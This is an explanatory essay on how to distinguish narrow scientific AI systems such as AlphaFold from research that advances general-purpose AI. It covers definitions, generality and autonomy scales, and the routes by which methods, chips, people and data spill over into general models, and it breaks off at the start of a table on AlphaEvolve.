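# Telling narrow scientific AI apart from work that speeds up artificial general intelligence

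## What the sorting is for, and the three criteria

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) covers projects with very different aims. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists use the predicted shapes to study how proteins work and to look for drugs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known results or code that has to pass a test. The training adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that were marked correct more likely.

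AlphaFold and training on checkable problems can both look like specialist work, the first on proteins and the second on sums and code. Improving AlphaFold gives biologists more accurate protein structures, but training on checkable problems improves a model that people also use to summarise documents, plan journeys and operate other software. Techniques of this sort, which developers apply after a model's initial training, account for a growing share of recent gains in these models' abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

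Someone who fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, may therefore welcome AlphaFold and oppose the training method. Karl von Wendt takes roughly this position in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. He backs a moratorium on AGI and wants developers to turn to powerful specialised systems, because he hypothesises that nobody can provably align a self-improving AGI with human values. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, would also stop short of AGI. He says physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist because it already has human ones, and he would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers better tools.

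Anyone acting on such a view needs a way to tell the projects apart. A campaigner has to choose which laboratories to criticise, and a legislator has to decide what a ban should exempt. Many projects are harder to classify than the two already mentioned.

### Definitions

Bengio and colleagues define AGI much as above, and call it hypothetical. Other definitions can change the verdict. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Much of this work is manual, so research on robot hands is a step towards AGI under OpenAI's definition but nearly irrelevant under the cognitive one. Common definitions used to include physical tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that these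 were dropped when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do many different kinds of task, such as a large language model. It need not be AGI. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, and Bengio and colleagues cite ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. They contrast the two terms, although Aguirre points out that many designs lie in between. The boundary is disputed even for AlphaFold, the standard example of narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a recent version, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to many tasks within molecular biology.

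Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more able, as distinct from work that makes them safer or applies them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it more strictly in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) as research aimed at making AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Its examples are making large language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. Training on verifiable rewards fits this definition well. Improving AlphaFold makes an AI system more able only at biology, so it fits the looser definition but not Anthropic's. Opponents of AGI worry mostly about research that adds to general capabilities, the abilities that raise a system's performance across many unrelated tasks.

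### How the term AGI divided the field

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a warning about arms races. Gubrud was describing AI that could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. The phrase did not spread from there. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, his former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead, and the book was published under that name.

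One rival term was "strong AI", whose opposite was "weak AI". Goertzel thought that calling existing programs weak needlessly insulted their builders, since Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was rather strong at chess. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had avoided this problem by contrasting strong AI with "narrow AI".

The judgement remained after the wording became politer. Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to researchers who thought, around the turn of the century, that colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while training computers to master single games. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, agreed. In a passage reproduced in the unsigned *AI AGI definitions timeline*, he wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than special-purpose ones.

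Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work towards AGI and everybody else, whose limited aims others considered frivolous. People who now fear AGI make the same division but favour the specialised work. Bryson also pointed out that many of the belittled goals, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. The enthusiasts of 2002 were therefore wrong to dismiss that work as a detour, and an opponent of AGI would have been wrong to accept it as harmless.

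### Differential technological development and its premise

Differential technological development is the idea of speeding up some technologies relative to others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. His reasoning in *Existential Risks* starts from the claim that bans are weak. A feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is enough for some technologies, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a destructive device that copies itself in the wild.

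People have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore advises slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many powers can attack. Work that advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security, though it may have other benefits.

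Differential development is compatible with rushing towards AGI. It recommends hastening the protein predictor and slowing the training method only if reaching AGI sooner would increase overall risk, and the original statement doesn't include that premise. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point whatever they did, whereas having it early would reduce other risks. In his view, a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first self-replicating nanoweapons and an adequate defence against them.

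The scheme supports a preference for narrow work only if one also assumes that reaching AGI sooner is bad, or at least risky. The weaker assumption is enough, since a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely but expects extra years to give safety research time to catch up already has a reason to prefer delay. Some of the companies building general-purpose AI have accepted a version of this. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to advance the rate of progress. It also held that serious safety research needs access to the largest models, and it described the resulting choice as a balancing act.

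Others reject the premise. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) favours faster progress because he expects it to bring billions of people alive today quicker medical advances, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He gives little weight to effects over the next billions of years, arguing that almost nobody considers them when deciding anything else. He says no government could justify decades of devastating war by calculating benefits over the next billion years, since nobody can predict such remote effects with any confidence.

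This is a good reply to one argument for delay, that even a small chance of losing a vast future outweighs any benefit to the living. It does not address the more ordinary fear that AGI might kill or disempower people who are alive now. The dispute over that fear is about evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics who expect their work to destroy the world offer no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites them.

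People on Barnett's side can still use the sorting, because estimating how much a project adds to general AI is separate from deciding whether that addition is welcome. Someone who wants AGI soon can count the same estimate in a project's favor and fund the training method ahead of the protein predictor. Someone undecided can see which of their choices depend on whether AGI is welcome. Both sides would see a loss if a law against AGI also shut down drug-discovery software, so both have an interest in drawing the line accurately.

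### Three criteria

Three questions tend to get mixed up when people call a project "just narrow AI".

- **Narrowness**: how small is the range of tasks that the system can do? This is a question about the system as it stands.
- **Contribution to general capabilities**: how much does the project advance AI that is better across many unrelated tasks, compared with what would have happened without it? That difference is the project's counterfactual contribution. It comes about through spillover, the part of a project's results, tools, money or people that ends up advancing general-purpose AI.
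- **Social value**: how much good does the project do, after subtracting the harm?

The three answers can occur in any combination. AlphaFold encourages the confusion because, on the usual view, it is narrow, adds little to general AI and does a lot of good. As one sign of that good, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that AlphaFold2 had expanded the range of proteins that scientists choose to study, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog by university teachers in North Carolina.

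A narrow system can contribute a good deal to general AI, as the game-playing programs did, while a broad one can contribute almost nothing. For example, a shop might set up a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's language model. The chatbot can discuss nearly any subject, but the shop has discovered nothing and trained nothing, so its only contribution to general AI is the fee it pays the developer.

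Neither property guarantees social value. A program that only writes convincing phishing emails, using techniques already well known in the field, is narrow and adds nothing to general capabilities, but it is still harmful.

A project's social value is no evidence that it contributes little to AGI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, and developers use it to make models more helpful and less harmful. It also makes them easier to sell. Safety researchers have long argued over whether the method was really safety research. Anthropic maintains that it was, partly because later safety techniques depended on it. Even if Anthropic is right, the method may also have sped up the business of general-purpose AI. For anyone who accepts the premise about AGI, such projects are difficult to judge because the same work brings both benefits and dangers,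 which have to be weighed against each other.

### What exactly is up for judgement

What is being judged matters as much as the criteria. A finished system, a research result, a team and a company can each get a different verdict, even when all four are connected to the same piece of work.

A program that translates between languages is fairly narrow as a finished system. But Google researchers working on translation in 2017 also produced the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model pick out the most relevant parts of its input. Most leading general-purpose models are now based on that design, so a critic who looked only at the translation program would have missed nearly everything that mattered about the project. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other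 software. When a company builds a narrow product on a general model, the product and the model should be classified separately.

Teams are harder to classify because their members carry skills from one project to the next. Companies mix narrow and general work. Google DeepMind makes both AlphaFold and the Gemini models, which are about as general as any AI, so knowing which company runs a project reveals little about the project itself. Anthropic sorts its own research by project into three groups: capabilities; "alignment capabilities", which develops new training methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. Some of its honesty research falls between the two alignment groups, so sorting by project reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

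Building a system is also separate from releasing it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially kept it for safety research. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Someone worried about the pace of AI could object to the training but approve of the delay before release.

Whether to sort a project, a company or a method depends on the decision at hand. A foundation usually pays for a project, so it needs to estimate the spillover from that project, whatever else the grantee does. A job-seeker joins a company, so a biologist who turns down Google DeepMind because of Gemini also gives up the chance to work on AlphaFold. A critic can object to one published training method without objecting to the protein work.

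## What makes an AI system narrow

People call an AI system narrow for at least five different reasons:

- Its developers trained it only on data for one task.
- It has a design that suits one task and no other.
- It can output only one kind of thing, such as a chess move or a protein structure.
- People deploy it for one purpose.
- It can't act on its own, and only supplies information to someone who then decides what to do.

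Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is narrow in every one of these senses. Its developers built and trained it for chess, it outputs only moves and assessments of positions, people use it only for chess, and a person or another program plays the moves. Many other systems are narrow in some senses and general in others. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can learn chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi with the same design, but each trained copy plays only one of them. The shop's customer-service chatbot described earlier has one purpose but runs on a general language model.

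A language model's training task can also make it look narrower than it is. Some people call these models narrow because developers train them only to predict words, but Aguirre thinks this is a mistake, since predicting text well takes many different abilities. A model that predicts both recipes and legal arguments has to pick up something about cooking and about law. The type of output can mislead in the same way. A model that produces only text can still write a computer program or suggest a diagnosis, whereas AlphaFold's output, the positions of the atoms in a molecule, is of little use outside molecular science.

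A system's inability to act is poor evidence that it is narrow, because autonomy and generality vary separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores AI systems on both, each from 0 to 5. It gives a Waymo driverless car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and it gives ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. These scores are judgements, but their order is hard to dispute, since the car does more without supervision and the chatbot does more kinds of thing.

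### A language model fine-tuned for chemistry

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes Chemma, a language model fine-tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers about chemical reactions. A model like Chemma has a narrow purpose and a narrow last stage of training, but its design, the text it can output and most of the data it first learned from are general. Whether to call it narrow AI depends on which of these facts matters most.

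In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) classify AI systems as task-specific or general-purpose by how their training starts. Developers of a task-specific system first choose a task, then collect examples with the correct answers, such as old loan applications with a record of who repaid, and train the system to reproduce those answers. Training for a general-purpose model starts with self-supervision, which doesn't require anyone to choose a final use. For language, developers hide words in ordinary text and train the model to fill them in, so the correct answers are already in the text. The model learns an internal representation of language that is useful for many later tasks.

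Fine-tuning modifies that representation without building a new one. People can fine-tune a model without knowing how its original developers made it, and for uses those developers didn't foresee. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model stays general-purpose even when someone fine-tunes it to make a single kind of prediction. Under this rule, a company can't make a general model count as narrow AI simply by selling it to chemists. But the rule classifies a model by its origin, which isn't enough to establish what the model can still do.

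Some models keep their general abilities after fine-tuning on a specialist field. In *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025), fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen2, a general language model, from 79 to 83 on university-level chemistry questions without lowering its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) describes fine-tuning two general models on German law. One of them, Gemma 3, went from 71.6 to 71.0 on a broad test of academic subjects, a difference within the noise, and gained two or three points on school science questions under one version of the training.

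Other models lose abilities by accident. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about the structure of molecules, compared ten chemistry models with the general models they came from, and eight of the ten scored lower. All the scores were below 10%, so the differences are small in absolute terms. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning made one family of models much better with SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Their accuracy at retrieving the right molecule rose from 27% to 72%, but the same training seems to have made them worse at reading molecules in more structured formats. Another chemistry model, Ether0, did worse than its original on nearly every task. A likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

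Both tests cover only chemistry, so they don't show that the models lost the ability to translate or write code. The mathematics and law results suggest that careful fine-tuning can avoid such losses. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't prove that a model is narrow. A chemistry model that can still plan a journey is a general model with a speciality. If heavy fine-tuning has removed nearly all its other abilities, the model is narrow in what it can do, although Wang and colleagues would still count it as general-purpose.

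### Why the classifications of AlphaFold conflict

AlphaFold would count as task-specific under the rule that Wang and colleagues propose. Its developers started with a task, predicting protein structures, and trained it mainly on sequences whose structures laboratories had already measured. This also makes AlphaFold easy to check, because testers can hold back some measured structures and compare them with its predictions. Wang and colleagues regard such checking as one of the main practical differences between the two types of AI, because a general-purpose model has no single task to test it on.

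Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although their working definition excludes systems specialised for one function or domain. The classification fits if the emphasis is on function, because biologists can use structure predictors to work out how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design ring-shaped protein fragments. But these tasks all belong to molecular biology, so AlphaFold 3 is still specialised by domain. They present the classification as a convention for their own report. Because the report also deals with biological weapons, they have good reason to include a flexible biological model.

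The "domain" half of the definition is more useful for questions about AGI, because AGI would have to do nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that can both design protein fragments and predict their shape is hardly any closer to drafting contracts or running economics experiments than one that can only predict their shape.

### Performance, generality and autonomy

AlphaFold is also extremely good at what it does, but a clumsy chatbot is more general. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately in a grid. The rows are levels of performance compared with people, and the columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table below uses the paper's examples,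 which date from September 2023, and omits its top row, which covers ordinary software without AI.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None yet |
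| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a program that writes English only against literate English speakers. A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level in the general column. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

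AlphaFold is at the bottom of the narrow column because it predicts structures better than the world's leading scientists. A car that could drive itself anywhere would probably be rated Exceptional or Superhuman, but it would still be narrow. A current AI agent, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, belongs in the general column, but the rating from 2023 no longer fits. Mathematics was a weak point then, and Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 leading systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. An agent's level depends on which tasks count and what share of them it must pass, and Morris and colleagues left both questions open. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, addresses the first by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

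Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, so two columns are too few. On their scale, a system at 1 has mastered a single task, such as one game, and a system at 2 has mastered a closely related set of tasks. A system at 3 works across several domains that need different cognitive abilities, one at 4 covers most human cognitive domains, and one at 5 covers them all. They give AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, a 1. They don't rate AlphaFold, but by their definitions AlphaFold 3 would get a 2, the same as the Waymo car. A 2 describes AlphaFold 3 better than "narrow" or "general-purpose" does, because it puts the system above a program for one game and below a chatbot.

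The grid also leaves out autonomy, which Morris and colleagues put on a separate scale, running from work that people do without AI to AI that acts entirely by itself. They point out that people can choose to give a very capable system little freedom. Aguirre instead includes autonomy in the definition of AGI, reading the initials as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks a system may be high in one or two of these without being especially dangerous, and that the most acute risks arise when all three are high, a combination he described in March 2025 as unique to humans.

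AlphaFold has high intelligence within its field, almost no autonomy and little generality. Aguirre gives a driverless car as an example of a system that is narrow and autonomous. GPT-4, which he lists as general-purpose AI, was both intelligent and general, but it mostly answered questions in a chat window, leaving people to act on the answers. Current agents have a good deal of all three properties. Claude Code, for example, can edit files, run programs and correct its own errors with little supervision.

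GPT-4's successors gained autonomy quickly, which suggests that the three properties don't offer equal protection. Developers can make a general model more autonomous by surrounding it with software that lets it plan and use tools. Aguirre expected this, giving a 90% chance that known techniques of this kind would bring AI to human level at pursuing goals. No comparable addition would enable AlphaFold to negotiate a lease. If somebody connected it to a language model, the language model would do the negotiating. A lack of generality should therefore reassure someone who wants to stay away from AGI more than a lack of autonomy does.

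### Whether generality is too vague to sort by

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that "general" means something definite, as all these schemes assume. They collect eight notions of generality from the research literature, where most papers that rely on the word never define it. Some of these notions concern what a system can do, such as the variety of its tasks, goals or types of data. Others concern whether it copes with examples unlike its training data, whether its performance surprises people, or whether it represents information internally in a general way. One of the eight distinguishes systems that can already do many tasks from systems that can be trained for any task, which is close to the disagreement over AlphaFold 3.

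Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for what happens when researchers cite a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. The postponed work becomes harder later. Engineers also can't test a product under normal operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every condition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose defining specific, measurable properties before arguing that any of them is desirable.

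Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, criticise the use of human intelligence as the standard for generality. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution specialised humans for surviving in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans. If human intelligence is itself specialised, then AI that matches it in every area isn't general either.

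Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. They say that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem.

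These arguments weaken the idea of AGI as a precise destination, but they do much less to undermine sorting systems into narrow and general, which requires only that some be clearly broader than others. A planner can usually tell a village from a city, even though no exact population separates them. Claude Code handles a wider variety of tasks, goals and types of data than Stockfish, and it would still be much more general if humans turn out to be specialists too. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on such comparisons themselves. They present AlphaFold as an exemplary specialist and argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, which makes sense only if people can tell a specialist from a generalist.

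The objection is stronger for systems like AlphaFold 3, which are narrow by some notions of generality and general by others. If every notion gives the same result, it hardly matters which one a critic has in mind. Otherwise, calling a system "narrow" without saying in what sense tells the listener very little, and a company can pick whichever sense suits it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right to ask for specific properties in these cases. Legislators can't leave doubtful cases alone as campaigners can, because they have to put every system on one side of a line. This is why some laws use cruder tests, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

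### A usable test

Aguirre says that narrow AI needs retraining before it can take on a new task, and that its scope is as predictable as that of ordinary software. A chess program may find moves that no human would have predicted, but it can only play chess. The kinds of tasks a general model can do are hard to predict. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired many abilities that they had neither intended nor foreseen.

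This suggests a test an outsider can run. The tester gives the trained model tasks from several unrelated fields without training it further, setting aside any restrictions that a particular product places on it. The model is general if it does useful work in many of those fields, whatever its label or purpose, and narrow if it works only within one. Morris and colleagues recommend judging AGI in much the same way, by a system's capabilities and potential, regardless of its internal process or how people have deployed it.

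AlphaFold and the driverless car are both narrow by this test, although the car needs a separate note saying that it acts by itself. Claude Code is general, since the model that writes the programs can also summarise a novel. The shop's chatbot is a general model with a narrow interface. The fine-tuned version of Qwen2 kept its skill at school mathematics, which is some evidence that it is still general, though a tester would want to try it on more than one other subject.

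Showing that a model is general is easier than showing that it is narrow. A few successes in unrelated fields are enough to show that it is general, but a model may fail a few tests only because the tester asked in the wrong way or chose the wrong fields. The form of a model's inputs and outputs can help show that it is narrow. AlphaFold takes in descriptions of molecules and outputs structures, so no request can make it write a letter. A model that reads and writes ordinary language isn't limited in this way, so a claim that it is narrow needs much more testing.

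Some cases remain open. A chemistry model may fail the tests because fine-tuning has damaged it, while the general model it came from is still available. The chemistry model is then narrow, but the project still depends on general-purpose AI. SynAsk, another chemistry system described in the review of organic synthesis, combines a fine-tuned language model with a store of chemical knowledge and specialist tools. Each tool may be narrow, but the combination is as broad as the language model that chooses among them, so the test should cover the whole system as well as its parts.

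Image generators are also hard to classify, because there is no agreed way to count tasks. Morris and colleagues classify DALL-E 2 as narrow, while Bengio and colleagues classify its successor, DALL-E 3, as general-purpose. Both programs make only pictures, but those pictures can illustrate a medical textbook or show a client what a kitchen might look like. Drawing a heart and drawing a kitchen could count as one task or two. The same problem arises within biology for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, which Bengio and colleagues also classify as general-purpose. In such cases it is better to state the system's range, for example "many tasks in genetics, none outside it", than to argue over the label.

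MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned Go, chess, shogi and a range of Atari video games, and Aguirre lists it as general-purpose AI. Its developers trained a separate copy on each game, so the copy trained for Go can't play chess, and each copy would count as narrow under the test. The training method is far less narrow, and other researchers can use it without using any of the original copies.

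## How narrow work feeds into general AI

Reuse of training methods like MuZero's belongs to the first of five main routes by which specialised work ends up advancing general-purpose AI:

- **Methods**: researchers elsewhere adopt a design or a way of training.
- **Hardware and software**: chips and programs made for one use turn out to run general models too.
- **Money and talent**: a success attracts investors, or the people behind it move on to general AI.
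- **Training data and test environments**: general AI learns from, or competes on, material that somebody collected for a narrower purpose.
- **Direct automation**: an AI system does part of the work of building better AI.

### Translation, photographs and Go

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The leading translation programs of the time read a sentence one word after another, so a computer had to finish with each word before it could start on the next. A transformer in training handles all the words at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the usual notation:

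Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables holding all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax produces the weights. Nothing in the formula refers to translation. Computing it consists almost entirely of multiplying tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very quickly.

The inventors tested the transformer on translating English into German and French, and on one smaller task, working out the grammar of English sentences. In June 2018 OpenAI took the half of the design that produces text and trained it to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, which produced the first GPT model. The inventors had partly foreseen such reuse. They wrote that they planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video, but they didn't predict that models based on it would write software.

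AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its five best guesses missed the right category for about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet's design, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, dates back to the 1980s and plays little part in today's language models, but other researchers adopted its approach of training a large neural network on a lot of data using graphics cards. Krizhevsky and his colleagues correctly expected their results to improve just from faster cards and bigger datasets, though they were writing about vision.

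Developers now train reasoning models in a similar order to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate moves from human games, a step that its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero skipped. It then had AlphaGo play against itself and reinforced the choices that led to wins. Reasoning models first learn to imitate human text, then practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations during a match, and this method has been harder to transfer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried AlphaGo-style search while developing its reasoning model R1, but had struggled to make the model improve that way.

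OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later, it used the algorithm to train ChatGPT on human preferences. The link between AlphaGo and reasoning models is less well documented. Their resemblance doesn't prove that one led to the other, because reinforcement learning is much older than both.

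DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI and chose games as a testing ground, so any spillover from AlphaGo was intended. The Toronto and Google teams had more immediate goals. But a careful reader could have noticed at the time that very little in any of the three methods depends on photographs, translation or Go. That reader still couldn't have known which of the many equally general methods would succeed.

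### What AlphaFold borrowed and what it gave back

AlphaFold 2, the version that won the 2020 protein structure prediction contest, relies heavily on attention. Its developers, led by John Jumper, lined up the sequences of related proteins in a table, with one protein in each row. Attention along the rows and columns helps the model find positions that tend to change together, a sign that they touch in the folded protein. The team also hid some entries and trained the model to fill them in, as Google had done with words when training its language model BERT. They took another technique from image classification, which was to train the model on its own confident predictions.

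The AlphaFold 2 team also invented new techniques. The model keeps an estimate of how every pair of amino acids is related, and "triangle updates" adjust these estimates three amino acids at a time, because the distances between three points must be consistent with each other. "Invariant point attention" ensures that the predicted shape doesn't depend on the protein's orientation. Both ideas spread to other protein models.

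There is no well-documented case of a leading general-purpose model using triangle updates or invariant point attention. Meta and DeepSeek have published the designs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which use neither. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose too little to rule this out, but it is doubtful because words in a sentence have no physical distances to reconcile, and the computation triangle updates require grows with the cube of the sequence's length, making them impractical for long documents. In AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind itself replaced invariant point attention with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

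Engineering methods have moved in the same direction. *ScaleFold* (2024) describes cutting AlphaFold's initial training time to 10 hours. Attention took up 34% of each training step, and the engineers sped it up with a program based on FlashAttention, which other researchers wrote for transformers in general. Routine steps such as updating the model's parameters took another 15% of the training time, partly because AlphaFold's parameters are scattered across more than four thousand blocks. The engineers merged these steps into a single program. A language model with fewer, larger blocks would probably gain much less from this.

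AlphaFold 2 has therefore borrowed far more from the methods of general AI than it has demonstrably contributed to them. Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and the prestige may also help general AI by making it easier for Google DeepMind to recruit people for Gemini, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Chips, people and data

The chips that run general AI developed from chips built for narrower purposes. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games rather than AI. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is more closely connected to specialised AI. In 2013 Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force the company to double its computing capacity. Google designed the first TPU partly in response. That chip could run a finished neural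 network but not train one. Later generations do both, and Google trains Gemini on them.

Software followed a similar path. Krizhevsky released his code for training neural networks on graphics cards, and other vision researchers built on it. In 2014 the chipmaker Nvidia published cuDNN, a library of fast basic operations for neural networks, which people still use to train models of every kind. But Google and Nvidia had other reasons to make these tools, so work on speech and vision may only have led them to do so sooner.

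People and money are easy to follow from one project to the next. In 2013 Google bought a company consisting of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, reportedly for $44 million. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Google agreed to buy DeepMind in January 2014, weeks after DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari games. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, later co-founded Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in 2025 to build general-purpose models.

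It is much harder to say what these people would have done otherwise. Sutskever might well have worked on general AI even if AlexNet had lost. Narrow projects also compete with general ones for engineers and chips, so somebody who spends five years on AlphaFold may slow Gemini slightly. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $600 million in 2025, which pays for work on medicines.

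Data can matter as much as method. AlexNet's success depended on ImageNet, millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled for research on recognising objects. The contest based on ImageNet also judged every entry by the same measure, which made AlexNet's lead clear.

A more recent example is mathlib, a large library of proofs that mathematicians built for the proof checker Lean to put mathematics on a firmer footing. Google DeepMind used mathlib to help train AlphaProof, which in 2024 was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is itself specialised, but Lean can check any model's proofs, so it can provide the automatic marking that training on checkable problems requires.

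Biologists spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank with measured structures, and AlphaFold couldn't have existed without them. There is no comparable evidence that those structures have made a general model better at anything outside biology. Training on lists of atomic positions exercises few of the skills that a chatbot or a programming agent needs, whereas training with a proof checker rewards careful reasoning.

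### Chip layouts and faster code

AlphaChip is a narrow program that may speed up general AI directly. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google described it in *Nature* in 2021. It places the large components of a computer chip one at a time, and its training rewards layouts with short wires and little congestion. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPU, its AI chip.

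Other chip designers dispute how good AlphaChip is. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips, and had used far less computing power. The reply weakens the San Diego test as evidence about the method Google ran, but it doesn't establish how much faster the TPUs became, because outsiders can't compare their layouts with the ones Google would otherwise have used.

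Better measurements exist for AlphaEvolve, a programming agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025 in the paper *AlphaEvolve*. A user supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini models propose changes, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round. The agent can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score.

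Google used AlphaEvolve on its own computing, with these results:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported effect |
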